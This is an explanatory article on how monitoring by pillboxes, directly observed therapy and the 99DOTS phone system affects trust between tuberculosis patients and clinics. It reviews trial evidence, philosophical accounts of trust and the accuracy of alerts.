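# How AI-mediated monitoring of people changes the relationships it is meant to support

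## When a system watches someone and reports to someone else

AI-mediated monitoring uses software to observe what a person does, says or writes, and reports the result to someone who is supposed to help, such as a nurse, a parent, a teacher or sometimes the police. Tuberculosis care has the longest record of it, because health workers watched patients swallow their pills for decades before software began doing part of this work. The same arrangement is now used in schools and chatbots. The people who set up these systems hope that learning of trouble earlier will let someone help earlier. Whether that happens depends partly on the system's accuracy and partly on how people behave once they know they may be reported.

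An electronic pillbox used in a South African trial is a simple example of this arrangement. The box holds a patient's tuberculosis tablets and rings and lights up at an hour the patient chose at enrolment. When the patient lifts the lid, the box logs a dose. If the lid stays shut, the patient gets a text message that day. After a second or third missed dose in the same week, a nurse or counsellor telephones, and after a fourth, somebody visits the patient at home. Mukora, Ahumah and colleagues (2023), in *Acceptability of using the medication monitor and experience of a differentiated care*, analysed interviews with 61 patients who had used the box.

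The patient is the watched person, whose behaviour or words the system observes. The system is the box and its database. The nurse is the recipient, the person or body that gets the system's reports. An alert is a message telling the recipient that something may be wrong. In ordinary care, the patient decides what to tell the nurse about missed tablets. The box gives the nurse a second source of information, which the patient does not control in the same way. The box only records when its lid moves, so the nurse still never sees the patient take a pill.

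### Four things a monitor can do

A monitor can remind the watched person, record what happens, alert a recipient, or trigger a penalty or loss of freedom. *Evaluation of implementation and effectiveness of digital adherence technology with differentiated care* (Tadesse, Mohammed and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in Ethiopia whose pillbox scheme does all four. The box rings at a set time to remind the patient to take a dose. It reports each opening over a mobile connection to a web platform, where health workers see a calendar of doses for every patient. If no opening is reported, the patient gets a text at 3 pm. The next day, the missed dose appears on the health worker's task list, and a phone call follows. Five missed doses in a row lead to a home visit. After more than fourteen in a row, staff consider taking the patient off the device and returning them to daily directly observed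 therapy (DOT), in which another person watches the patient swallow each dose.

Health researchers call this increase in contact "differentiated care", and clinicians may well see its last step, DOT, as closer support. But Tadesse and colleagues associate DOT with stigma, lost autonomy and lost income, so it can work as a penalty for the patient even if nobody intended one.

A pillbox that reminds patients to take their medicine may also report to a nurse, and evidence that the reminder helps isn't evidence that the reporting does. In interviews for *Acceptability of Digital Adherence Technologies to support people with drug-susceptible TB*, published in September 2025, South African patients praised the pillbox alarm and credited it with better adherence, meaning taking medicine as prescribed. Their accounts support the reminder, but not yet the nurse's monitoring. If patients given both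 do better in a trial than patients given ordinary care, the reminder alone might explain the result.

The pillbox works without AI, using a switch, a clock and a rule that sets the response to a given number of missed openings. AI removes the limits that human attention used to set on monitoring. A health worker with hundreds of patients cannot watch every video of every dose, but software can process them all. It can also interpret material that no switch could register, such as a pupil's essay, a long conversation with a chatbot or a face on a screen. Interpretation brings its own errors, such as mistaking a song lyric about wanting to die for the writer's own wish. Software can also act before any human has looked. In the Ethiopian scheme, the first text goes out automatically, but a health worker makes the phone call and can hold off if they know of a network fault. A system that messages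 a parent or the police directly doesn't give anyone the chance to intervene first.

### Two expectations

Supporters of monitoring expect it to reveal lapses, so that help arrives sooner and people lapse less often. In the South African interviews, a 36-year-old man who had missed enough doses to be in the home-visit group said it "felt good knowing that there were people who cared for me". A 37-year-old woman described forgetting her pills, being called and asked why the box was still shut, and going to take them. For this to work generally, the record has to be right, the recipient has to act on it, and the action has to fit the cause of the lapse. A phone call helps someone who forgot, for example, but does much less for someone whose clinic is too far away.

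Critics expect observation to signal distrust and lead people to withdraw, hide things, or do only what is measured. The interviews also contain some evidence of this. One man described being "too scared that it might alert the clinic". Another patient, embarrassed when the alarm rang in a taxi, would open the box and close it again. An 18-year-old felt that the home visitors were gossiping about him.

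Both expectations can hold for one person. The man who feared the alert said in the same answer that the box really helped. Better adherence therefore does not show which expectation is right, because fear may improve adherence but do harm elsewhere, for instance when the same patient has to decide whether to admit to drinking. Partly for this reason, experimenters have tried to isolate the distrust signal in settings where little else varies. The interviews also probably make the box look better than it was. Mukora and colleagues selected 85 patients, but could not reach 12 and another 6 declined. Anyone who had withdrawn from the clinic would most likely be among those 18. The researchers also say that support from research staff may have improved patients' experience of the scheme.

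### Trust, and what checking does to it

In an influential account, *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier first approximated trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". When we trust someone, we leave them able to do harm and are confident that they won't. This acceptance need not be a decision. Baier explained in her *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997) that she had never meant a voluntary act, like accepting an offer of marriage.

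People can rely on someone without trusting them. Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular habits, and if he had slept in one day they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. A shopper can rely on a would-be poisoner's fear of the security guards without trusting the poisoner. On this account, a clinic that counts only on a patient's fear of a home visit relies on the patient but has stopped trusting them.

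In Baier's account, someone who entrusts a valued thing to another person also lets that person decide, within limits, how to look after it. One of her examples of these limits applies fairly well to alerts. Someone who confides troubles to a friend trusts her to listen and, usually, to keep them to herself. The friend is not generally entitled to remove the source of the worry without asking, which Baier calls "interfering impertinence". People who build a system that turns confidences into reports run the same risk, even if they mean well.

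Monitoring makes the clinic less vulnerable to the patient's failings, since it no longer has to take the patient's word. But the patient now has to trust the clinic more, because the clinic holds a daily record that it can use well or badly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* says there may be a threshold beyond which more monitoring means less trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives an example past that threshold, in which someone trusts a driver to go straight home and then secretly follows the car all the way. Negligible checking doesn't reduce trust in this way. Neither does buying extra insurance before lending a teenager the car, because insurance limits the harm if things go wrong without interfering with the teenager's driving. Parents sometimes lend the car so that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible,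 which philosophers call therapeutic trust, and hiding a tracker under the seat would undermine that aim. These examples don't show where the threshold lies for a given patient or pupil, and finding it requires evidence.

Baier also proposed a moral test, under which a decent trust relationship should not depend on threats against the trusted party or on that party's success in covering up breaches of trust. More generally, each side should be able to learn what the other is relying on without the relationship breaking down. A school that relies on pupils not realising that software reads their messages would fail the test. She allowed exceptions, since some fear of the police is proper, and she worried that the test covers only two people at a time and leaves out the network around them. That gap matters here because at least three parties are involved. She was also wary of applying the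 test to healthy relationships: "Trust is a fragile plant, which may not endure inspection of its roots". By inspection she meant examining the trust itself, though later writers have applied the line to monitoring.

Some philosophers object that people trust strangers without presuming any goodwill in them. In Katherine Hawley's alternative account, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to trust people is to rely on them to do what they have committed to doing. This account is useful for studying monitoring because researchers can compare what a clinic or school told people about the reports with what it then did.

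Onora O'Neill, also a philosopher, wrote about the auditing of public services in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures. She argued that checking cannot replace trust, because guarantees are never complete and somebody has to trust the auditors. Checking can also distort the work. Those who check tend to choose indicators "for ease of measurement and control", and the people being checked respond to the indicators. Schools pick the exam board with the easier paper, and hospitals favour whichever procedures shorten waiting lists fastest. Record-keeping also takes up time that doctors could spend with patients. She concluded that "currently fashionable methods of accountability damage rather than repair trust".

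The evidence for that conclusion is thin. O'Neill observed only that reports of mistrust grew in the same years as auditing did, and elsewhere in the lectures she doubted that people had really stopped trusting. Her point about indicators is stronger. It concerned professionals under audit, and a tuberculosis patient is in a much weaker position, but it applies to both. An opened lid stands in for a swallowed tablet much as an exam pass stands in for learning. O'Neill did not want to abolish checking. Under her "intelligent accountability", people would explain their work to others with the time and experience to judge it.

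In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that scrutiny changes what people do, as well as making them invent presentable reasons, as O'Neill feared. The watchdog Charity Navigator long rated charities mainly on low overheads, and charities cut spending on staff and administration so far that they could no longer work well. But Nguyen also insists that unchecked trust protects bias and corruption. He considers surveillance most justified when the people being watched are likely to be corrupt and those watching are careful and well-intentioned, and worst when skilled, good-hearted people answer to unthinking overseers.

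### Recognising the effects in a study

These ideas are useful only if researchers can spot them in data. The best evidence of trust is a choice that carries a risk, such as telling a nurse about missed doses when the patient could have said nothing. Questionnaires are weaker evidence, as O'Neill argued, because people often say they distrust institutions that they go on using. She also cautioned that what people do is poor evidence of trust or mistrust when they have no choice, as in a compulsory scheme.

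Coercion is getting someone to comply by threatening a loss. A researcher can look for written penalties in the protocol, or for interviews in which people say they complied because they feared the consequences. Resistance is open refusal, such as declining to enrol, leaving the device at home, complaining, or dropping out. It is the easiest response to count because the recipient can see it.

Gaming a monitor means producing the signal it records without doing what the signal stands for. One of 67 patients in a study left his pill box at home when he stayed with relatives and had someone open and close it when it rang. He may have been gaming the monitor, or he may have taken his tablets with him and swallowed them elsewhere, as other patients did. The log would be the same in both cases, so to identify gaming, researchers need a separate measure of whether the patient took the drug, such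 as a urine test.

Concealment means withholding information, or avoiding the service, because a report may follow. It is the hardest response to detect because the system has nothing to record when people say nothing or stay away. A fall in alerts might mean that fewer people are in trouble, or that more of them have learned what not to say. Anonymous surveys can help distinguish between these explanations, as can comparing attendance before and after the reporting began.

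### Reading the figures

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a monitor classifies people. Sensitivity is the share of actual positives it catches, and specificity is the share of actual negatives it leaves alone. "Positive" has to be defined each time, since with a pillbox it could mean a dose taken or a dose missed. People who receive the alerts also need the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct.

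The figures below are invented. A system reads the messages of 10,000 people, of whom 100 are in danger. "Positive" means in danger. The system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In danger | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not in danger | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of about 15%. The negative predictive value, the share of "no alert" verdicts that are correct, is 99.9%, which sounds splendid until one recalls that 99% of these people were safe to begin with. The general formula is:

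positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of people who have the condition. If it rises from 1% to 20% and the system stays the same, the positive predictive value, or the share of alerts that are correct, rises to 82%. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* makes the same point about hospital alerts for rare events. Even with sensitivity and specificity both at 99%, about one alert in three is false when prevalence is 2%. A person wrongly flagged may get an unexplained phone call or find an officer at the door.

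Accuracy measured before people know about a monitoring system may not last, because people who know they are watched can change their behavior. If people in danger stop writing about it, the system's sensitivity falls even though its code hasn't changed. Textbooks treat sensitivity and specificity as largely stable properties of a test, which is more reasonable for a blood test than for a system like this.

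The trials often report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repeated studies. If the interval for a difference includes zero, it remains possible that there is no difference. Some of the trials are cluster-randomised, which means they assign whole clinics or districts, rather than individuals, to the treatments compared. Tadesse and colleagues, for example, assigned 78 Ethiopian health facilities to pillboxes, medication labels with codes that patients text in, or standard care.

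## Directly observed therapy for tuberculosis

Curing tuberculosis takes at least six months of pills, and patients often feel well long before the course ends. One South African patient, who did eventually finish treatment, said, "When I feel better, I don't take the tablets." Munro, Lewin and colleagues (2007) quote the remark in *Patient Adherence to Tuberculosis Treatment*, a review of 44 qualitative studies, and cite an estimate that up to half of all patients don't complete treatment.

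An unfinished course can harm other people too. The patient may stay infectious for longer, and the surviving bacteria may become resistant to the drugs. *Moving Beyond Directly Observed Therapy for Tuberculosis* (Metcalfe, O'Donnell and Bangsberg, 2015) explains that resistance often develops when only one drug is acting on the bacteria. Doctors therefore prescribe several at once and want patients to take them all. Health services have relied on DOT for decades to make sure they do.

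### How watching became policy

Before there were effective drugs, patients who could get a place went to a sanatorium, where staff were on hand all day. In 1955 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked three British researchers to advise India on drug treatment outside hospital, including the risk to patients' close contacts. One of them, Fox, recalled in *Tuberculosis in India, Past, Present and Future* (1990) setting up a research centre in Madras, now Chennai, that compared treatment in a sanatorium outside the city with treatment at home, where no nurse was there to see whether patients took their pills.

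Karumbi and Garner (2015), in *Directly observed therapy for treating tuberculosis*, trace direct observation to studies in Madras and Hong Kong in the 1960s. A 1996 *BMJ* editorial, *Directly observed therapy for tuberculosis*, traces it to British drug trials in Africa, Asia and London in the late 1940s and early 1950s. In both accounts, the method began in research, where nobody could tell whether a drug worked without knowing that patients took it, and clinics later adopted it for a different purpose.

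Less frequent dosing made observation more practical because clinics had fewer doses to watch. Fox's list of the treatments that India's national programme offered in 1989 includes a daily one that took eight months and 240 doses, and a twice-weekly one that took six months and 52 doses.

The version of DOT that spread around the world came largely from Tanzania, where the epidemiologist Karel Styblo helped to build a national programme from the late 1970s. Carter (2025), in *Historical Perspective DOT*, writes that rifampicin was highly effective but expensive, and that Styblo feared a weak programme would breed resistance to it. The eight-month treatment that Tanzania adopted in 1982 therefore included rifampicin for only the first two months, and Styblo recommended observing patients throughout those months. Six months of supervised rifampicin would have cost too much. In Carter's account,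 Styblo intended the observation to prevent resistance to the drug, not specifically to make patients finish their treatment.

WHO turned to Styblo for advice in 1989 and declared tuberculosis a global emergency in 1993. It promoted the model as DOTS, short for "directly observed treatment, short-course". Its five parts were political commitment, diagnosis by microscope, a reliable drug supply, a system for recording results, and a standard course of drugs taken under observation. DOT refers only to the observation. aidsmap's *Family support just as good as directly observed therapy for TB treatment* quotes two reviewers, one of them Garner, who noted that as late as 1997, no trial had tested direct observation in tuberculosis.

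WHO then softened its position in stages. By 2002 its guide described supervised therapy "which may include DOT", adapted to the setting and carried out by someone the patient accepted. *Dignity over DOT* (Vo, Ashesh and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in 2017 WHO recommended counselling, digital devices and flexible forms of DOT, and replaced the term "DOT" with "treatment support". Many national programmes have still kept DOT as their standard.

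### A patient's day

A patient's obligations under DOT depend mostly on who is watching and where. At the clinics near Cape Town that took part in a trial in 1994 and 1995, new patients had to come in five days a week for eight weeks, and those on a second course for twelve. After that, they came three days a week until treatment ended. The clinics saw them only during normal working hours. A nurse signed and dated a card at each visit, which stayed at the clinic.

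*Exploring Manifestations of TB-Related Stigma Experienced by Women in Kolkata, India* describes a church-supported clinic where patients swallow their pills in front of a nurse or lay worker three times a week for two months. For the next four months, they collect a week's supply at a time and must return the empty packs to get more. The clinic can't tell from an empty pack whether the patient took the pills.

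Patients travel less when they are observed at or near home. In one of the Cape Town communities, some patients took their tablets at the house of a lay health worker, who went looking for them if they missed a day. In the hill districts of Nepal, volunteers or village health workers usually visited patients at home. Other Nepali patients chose a member of their household, who received a week's drugs at a time and watched them take every dose. A programme in Australia also had relatives observe treatment, and a nurse telephoned every week and visited every fortnight.

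WHO long opposed using relatives as observers because, according to *Type of Treatment Supporters in Successful Completion of Tuberculosis Treatment*, most have no medical training and they may not have enough influence over the patient. But *Family-member DOTS and community DOTS for TB control in Nepal* (2006), the report of the Nepali trial, notes that no evidence supported WHO's advice. Karumbi and Garner later pooled that trial with one from Swaziland and found little or no difference in cure between family observers and community health workers. They also found little or no difference between observation at home and at a clinic.

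Many patients officially under DOT are not observed. *Evaluation of directly observed treatment for tuberculosis in the Bojanala health district* reports a survey of 88 South African patients, of whom about 55% said someone had consistently observed them and about 39% said nobody had. Yet 91% reported missing no treatment in the preceding month. Some of these patients were evidently keeping up their treatment without an observer, although people tend to overstate their own adherence.

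### What the trials found

Karumbi and Garner reviewed the trials of DOT for Cochrane, using a fixed method to gather them and pool their results. They included 11 randomised trials with 5,662 participants, run between the mid-1990s and 2008. Six of the trials compared DOT with self-treatment, in which patients take their pills at home unobserved.

A patient counted as cured if the laboratory found tuberculosis bacteria in their sputum (coughed-up mucus) at the start and none in the last month of treatment. Five trials with 1,645 patients reported cure rates. The pooled risk ratio, which is the cure rate under DOT divided by the cure rate under self-treatment, was 1.08 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.27). If 62% of self-treating patients are cured, which was typical of these trials, the estimate for DOT is 67%, with an interval of 56% to 78%. The risk ratio for completing treatment was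 1.07 (0.96 to 1.19), based on six trials with 1,839 patients.

These intervals include no effect, but they also include a benefit that any programme would be glad to have. The trials disagreed with one another as well. When Karumbi and Garner grouped them by how often the clinic saw the self-treating patients, a pattern appeared:

| Clinic contact for self-treating patients | Trials (patients) | Risk ratio for cure with DOT (95% interval) |
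|---|---:|---:|
| Monthly | 2 (900) | 1.15 (1.06 to 1.25) |
| Every two weeks | 1 (497) | 0.96 (0.83 to 1.12) |
| Weekly | 2 (248) | 0.90 (0.68 to 1.21) |

DOT did better only in trials where the comparison patients visited the clinic once a month. Most of the patients in those trials come from a Thai trial, the largest of all, in which the cure rate was 76% under DOT and 67% under self-treatment. Patients under DOT could choose their observer, and about 85% chose a relative. Health workers also visited the homes of patients observed by relatives or community members, twice a month at first, to check the treatment card, count the pills and test urine. Self-treating patients got a month's drugs and no supervision between clinic visits. The extra cures may therefore have come from the observation, the home visits or both. Karumbi and Garner think the difference in contact is the more likely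 explanation.

The South African trial was less favourable to DOT. In *Randomised controlled trial of self-supervised and directly observed treatment of tuberculosis*, Zwarenstein, Schoeman and colleagues (1998) assigned 216 adults in two poor communities near Cape Town to either the clinic routine described above or self-treatment. Treatment succeeded for 60% of the self-treating patients and 54% of those under DOT. The 90% confidence interval for that difference ran from 5 points in favour of DOT to 17 points in favour of self-treatment. Among patients on a second course of treatment, self-treatment succeeded for 74% and DOT for 42%, and the confidence interval for that difference excluded zero.

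That last figure is surprising because people who need a second course seem the most obvious candidates for observation. But it comes from one part of a small trial, and Karumbi and Garner see a high risk of bias from incomplete outcome data because the researchers excluded different numbers of patients from the two groups. They found no such problem with how the trial assigned patients. A plausible explanation is that patients on a second course had twelve weeks of daily clinic visits instead of eight. Patients under DOT miss a dose when they can't get to the clinic, while those treating themselves still have the pills at home.

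The Pakistani trial was larger and more rigorous. Walley, Khan and colleagues (2001), in *Effectiveness of the direct observation component of DOTS for tuberculosis*, first brought services at three sites up to WHO's guidelines, then assigned 497 adults to observation by a health worker, observation by a family member, or self-treatment. Cure rates were 64% with a health worker, 55% with a family member and 62% with self-treatment. Patients in the health-worker group had to meet their observer six days a week for the first two months. For the other six months, they collected their pills twice a month and took them on their own. Patients could attend a health facility only if the return journey was under two kilometres, took less than two hours and cost less than ten rupees. An unmarried woman also needed a relative to go with her. The others met a community health worker at or near their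 home.

Even with those limits on distance, many patients did not keep to the observation they were assigned. Khan, Walley and colleagues (2005) interviewed 32 patients in depth for *Tuberculosis patient adherence to direct observation*, and 13 of them, mostly from the health-facility group, had not kept to it. These 13 blamed the inconvenience, while patients more generally mentioned travel costs, illness and the need to work. Staff at the facilities "expressed cynical and uncaring views", and even the friendlier community health workers arranged the observation to suit their own schedules.

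### What equal cure rates mean

Both trials analysed patients in the group they were assigned to, whether or not anyone watched them take their pills. They therefore measured the effect of a health service adopting DOT, which can differ a good deal from the effect of watching a patient swallow every pill. The effect of the policy matters more to a health ministry, because a method that works only for people who can get to it every day will achieve less in a country where many can't.

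Clinics still monitored all the self-treating patients in these trials, so the trials don't show that patients do just as well when left alone. In Cape Town, these patients had to visit the clinic each week, or send a relative, and hand in a card on which they had recorded every day's pills, though they could have lied on it. The Cape Town trial tested whether having a nurse watch patients take their pills adds anything to a weekly visit and the patient's own record, and it found no sign that it does.

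The review also did not measure drug resistance, the danger that worried Styblo. Its outcomes were cure and treatment completion. Karumbi and Garner cite a 2013 analysis that found no difference between DOT and self-treatment in acquired resistance or relapse, but they had doubts about it because its ten studies differed widely, half were not randomised, and a single study probably accounted for the result.

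The way a trial measures completion can also hide a difference between groups. One trial in the review gave preventive treatment to 300 people in Baltimore who injected drugs, and 79% completed it whether or not they were observed. Observed patients counted as completing treatment if a nurse had seen them take at least 80% of their doses. The others had to attend six monthly visits and say that they had taken 80%. If some of them exaggerated, observation worked better than the figures suggest.

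The trials did not measure trust. Zwarenstein and colleagues suggested that supportive relationships might improve treatment more than "the authoritarian surveillance implicit in" direct observation. They may be right, but their trial compared cure rates, not relationships, so an observed patient who felt humiliated would count the same as one who felt looked after with the same treatment outcome.

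Supporters of DOT have criticised the trials. Thomas Frieden, who had run New York City's tuberculosis programme, argued in 2007 that they had not carried out direct observation properly. Karumbi and Garner call this unreasonable, because the researchers did what they could, and observation may be even harder to carry out outside a trial. Pope and Chaisson (2003), in *TB treatment*, also doubted that the South African, Thai and Pakistani trials had measured DOT validly, because none had delivered DOT as the paper defined it or accounted for the other help patients received. The objection about other help applies most clearly to the Thai trial, the only large trial with a result in DOT's favour.

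### New York City and the package

The best-known argument for DOT comes from New York. The city cut clinics and staff in the 1980s, and by 1989 fewer than half of the people who started treatment were completing it. In 1992, according to Carter, 3,811 people in the city had tuberculosis, about three times as many as ten years earlier, and one in five of them had bacteria resistant to the main drugs. Within two years the epidemic was receding, and many people gave DOT most of the credit.

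But New York had also rebuilt its entire tuberculosis system, and the budget rose from $4 million to $40 million. With that much more money, clinics can diagnose people sooner, keep drugs in stock and look for patients who stop coming. We can't tell how much observation contributed, because there is no comparison city that spent the money without observing patients.

Defenders can reply that nobody proposed observing patients while neglecting the rest of the clinic's work. Carter distinguishes case management, in which staff look after the patient throughout treatment and use observation as one of their tools, from dose verification, which only counts the pills a patient is seen to swallow. *Directly observed therapy and tuberculosis* (Noyes and Popay, 2007), a review of qualitative research with patients, providers and policymakers, also describes DOT as part of a package. *Effectiveness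 of a Strategy to Improve Adherence to Tuberculosis Treatment* (2007) tested such a package in Senegal, after researchers had found that DOT was poorly applied, clinics were supervised too little, and there was no strategy for finding patients who had stopped treatment. Karumbi and Garner left that trial out of their review because its design could not separate the effect of observation from that of the rest of the package.

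The package argument is a good reason to fund clinics properly but a weaker reason to watch people swallow pills, because a package can succeed even if observation adds very little. To test whether observation helps, researchers would have to give every patient a decent service and observe only some of them. The Pakistani trial did nearly that, and the observed patients did no better than the others.

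Some evidence does favor directly observed therapy (DOT). *Directly Observed Therapy and Improved Tuberculosis Treatment Outcomes in Thailand* (2008) followed 8,031 patients in ordinary care and concluded that DOT was associated with better outcomes. Health workers observed 24% of the patients, relatives observed 59%, and nobody observed 18%. The researchers adjusted for measured differences between the groups but could not adjust for everything, and a patient with a relative willing to sit with them every day probably has other advantages.

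In 1993 New York City also changed its health code so that the health commissioner could order a patient to accept DOT, or detain someone who was no longer infectious but whose past behaviour suggested that they would not finish treatment. Unlike isolating an infectious person, which prevents an immediate danger to others, detaining someone who is no longer infectious rests on a prediction, and a record of missed doses is an obvious basis for it. Once a city has this power, the health worker who watches a patient take their pills is also collecting evidence that could be used to detain the patient. The patient may still like and trust that worker, but others can no longer infer this from the patient's compliance.

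Predictions about which patients will be unreliable have a poor reputation. Before the epidemic, American doctors normally let patients treat themselves unless they expected them to be unreliable, so prejudice could easily affect whom they trusted. One remedy was to observe everyone. *An ethical road map to universal DOT* (1997) describes a health policy working group that met to consider this idea, which some members found disturbing. Observing everyone is fairer because it singles nobody out, but it puts a daily burden on people who would have taken their pills anyway.

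### Cared for or policed

The 44 studies that Munro and colleagues reviewed, published between 1969 and 2006, covered about 3,200 patients, relatives, health workers and others on several continents. Some patients objected to the observation itself. A Pakistani man could not see why someone else should give an adult his medicine: "I felt very awkward, and tried to take my medicines myself." More of the quoted complaints are about how staff behaved. A homeless woman in the United States said staff treated her "like a dog" once she was past the first nurse.

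A Bolivian woman's account comes closest to the self-defeating effect that critics of monitoring predict. She had missed a day of treatment and was afraid that the doctor would scold her, so she did not go back for more pills. One missed dose would have done little harm, but her fear cost her the rest of her supply. A man in Britain, whose doctor was also following up his treatment, remembered how much time the doctor had spent with him and how badly he had needed his doctor's reassurance that he would be cured.

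People outside the clinic can also see treatment records. A Vietnamese refugee in the United States said a nurse had told patients that untreated tuberculosis would show up when they applied for a job, so they needed proof that they had completed treatment. A patient who expects employers to see the record has a strong reason to finish treatment and an equally strong reason not to admit to missing pills.

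In many of the studies, the main obstacles were practical problems such as transport and lost earnings, which were unrelated to how patients felt about being watched. A man in Burkina Faso said that patients had only camels, donkeys or carts to reach the health centre, and that some were too ill to use them. A South African said that his whole family would suffer if he could not earn. For people in this position, daily observation adds to the problem that already makes them miss doses. These quotations can't show how common each experience is, and Munro and colleagues judged many of the studies to be poorly reported.

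### "Dignity over DOT"

The complaint that DOT demeans patients is an old one. aidsmap reported that the activist Zackie Achmat told tuberculosis specialists that DOTS "has its roots in paternalistic public health approaches". Vo and colleagues made the complaint again in December 2025, in an opinion article calling for the end of DOT. They belong to WHO's civil society task force on tuberculosis and write as campaigners.

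The paper's main testimony comes from Phumeza Tisile, who survived an extensively drug-resistant form of the disease. With DOT, she says, "already it starts with the assumption that the person won't take their medication". Nobody explained to her why someone had to watch her take it, and she took it personally. She points out that people with other chronic illnesses go to clinics without being observed, and that having to turn up every day adds to the stigma of tuberculosis.

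The article's strongest figures are about money. Vo and colleagues cite WHO's summary of surveys in 20 countries, in which an average of 47% of affected families faced catastrophic costs, defined as more than a fifth of annual household income. Treatment support such as DOT was associated with 1.5 times the risk of such costs. DOT may not be the cause, since programmes may well observe their poorest or sickest patients most. But it is easy to believe that DOT raises costs, because someone who travels to a clinic every working day pays fares and loses wages. Karumbi and Garner cite a Brazilian study in which observation doubled patients' indirect costs, and a Pakistani estimate of $310 for observation at a health facility, against $164 for self-treatment.

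Vo and colleagues have less evidence about trust, though they conclude without qualification that "surveillance is the antithesis of trust." They write that evidence links mutual trust between patient and provider to better outcomes, but the support they cite is Tisile's testimony. They also warn that DOT may drive people away from health services and push the disease underground, but they give no data on how often this happens.

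Tisile's own story complicates the slogan that surveillance is the opposite of trust. The nurses at first gave her a week's medicine at a time, then a month's once they felt they "trusted" her (the quotation marks are hers). She clearly resented having to earn trust on the clinic's terms, but the nurses did come to trust her through a period of checking, and they relaxed their supervision as that trust grew. The slogan is also hard to reconcile with the South African pillbox patients who felt cared for when someone followed up their missed doses.

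A clinic still signals that it expects patients to fail when it watches them because of their diagnosis, rather than anything they have done, and doesn't tell them why. The nurses could have told Tisile that tuberculosis spreads through the air, so an unfinished course of treatment can endanger other people in a way that most chronic illnesses don't. She might have rejected that reason. But under Baier's test, trust must survive each side knowing what the other relies on, and a clinic that gives no reason never finds out whether it would. Patients in the Thai trial could at least choose who watched them, although the researchers never told them that they were in a study.

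Vo and colleagues want programmes to spend the money on support instead, and suggest comparing DOT with trials that gave patients food in India or social and economic help in Peru. That would be a better test than another comparison with self-treatment, because it would compare observation with help for the problems that make people miss doses. They are less sure about the digital tools that WHO now recommends, such as phone-based systems, pillboxes and video. Many tuberculosis activists dispute that these differ from DOT, since they are also a form of surveillance. Carter, a physician who has long worked in tuberculosis programmes, worries that programmes using the new devices can verify doses but lose the case management that once came with observation.

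## 99DOTS: a phone call for every dose

India's tuberculosis programme used to have most patients travel to a health centre three times a week for DOT. In 2014 it introduced daily doses, and its managers worried that a daily trip would be too much for patients. A pillbox that reports when it is opened would have let them stay at home, but a conventional one with a mobile connection cost at least $100. 99DOTS does a similar job with a paper envelope and any working phone. It is a digital adherence technology (DAT), a term for phone services, pillboxes, video apps and sensors that record doses and show the record to health workers. Cross, Gupta and colleagues (2019, *99DOTS*) chose the name because they hoped to keep "99% of the benefits at 1% of the cost". By October 2018 more than 200,000 patients had enrolled.

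### From the pill to the calendar

A health worker wraps each blister pack in a paper envelope and seals it. To get the day's pills out, the patient breaks a perforated flap in the paper and finds a phone number behind it. The patient calls the number free of charge. A computer answers, plays a thank-you message, hangs up, and identifies the patient by caller ID. The patient's calendar on the health worker's screen shows days with a call in green and days without one in red. After several red days, the system texts the health worker and lists the patient for a phone call or a home visit.

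The designers chose calls over text messages because few patients could text. When they surveyed 105 patients who had both tuberculosis and HIV, only 19% said they could send and receive messages.

The numbers are hidden to make false reports harder. The Indian version uses 60 of them, and patients can't predict which one is behind the next pill. A single call is weak evidence of a dose, since a patient could redial yesterday's number. But repeated redialling or guessing will eventually produce a run of calls that matches no envelope. The software finds the printed pattern that best fits the patient's calls and counts the calls that don't match it as errors. In simulations by Cross and colleagues, it caught over 90% of errors.

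The designers later had to loosen this check. Patients were supposed to take the pills in a fixed order, but only 46% made at least 90% of their calls in the right order, and field visits confirmed that few had understood the instruction. New envelopes let patients take the pills in any order. A cheaper printing method also reduced the number of different patterns, which made it easier to reuse an old envelope unnoticed. Health workers' screens show only the most common error, which is calling the same number several days in a row.

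Cross and colleagues expected little cheating because patients gain no money from a false report. But patients have more than money at stake, since a red calendar can lead to a scolding or a home visit. Even a call for every dose shows only that the pills were removed from the pack.

### What the urine tests found

In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of 99DOTS*, Thomas, Kumar and colleagues (2020) compared patients' calls with urine tests for isoniazid, one of the standard tuberculosis drugs. They recruited patients from 11 clinics in Mumbai, where none of those enrolled had HIV, and five in Chennai and Vellore, where all of them did. At least three weeks later, on a randomly chosen day, a researcher visited the patient's home unannounced and asked for a urine sample. The test, which changes colour if the urine contains isoniazid, detects nearly every dose taken between 6 and 48 hours earlier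 and almost none taken more than 72 hours earlier.

Patients counted as adherent if they had called in a dose 6 to 48 hours before the visit, and as non-adherent if their last reported dose was more than 72 hours before it. The researchers excluded the 8% of results that fell between these times, where the test is unreliable, and analysed 597 patients.

*The performance of digital technologies for measuring tuberculosis medication adherence*, a systematic review by Zary, Mohamed and colleagues (2024), lists the counts behind the study's percentages. "Positive" means taking the medicine, so a false positive is a person the record wrongly shows as taking it. The right-hand column adds the doses that health workers entered themselves.

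| | Patients' calls only | Calls plus health workers' entries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Taking medicine, recorded as taking it (true positives) | 368 | 446 |
| Not taking it, recorded as taking it (false positives) | 28 | 44 |
| Taking it, recorded as missing doses (false negatives) | 157 | 79 |
| Not taking it, recorded as missing doses (true negatives) | 44 | 28 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 85% |
| Specificity | 61% | 39% |

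Based on the calls alone, 201 people appeared to be missing doses, but 157 of them had the drug in their urine. A health worker who telephoned all 201 would have found 44 people who had stopped, at least for the past few days, and spent more than three-quarters of the calls on people who were taking their pills.

The record also missed people who needed help. The urine test found no drug in 72 patients. Of these, 28 had called in a recent dose, so a health worker looking at their calendars would have seen no reason to contact them.

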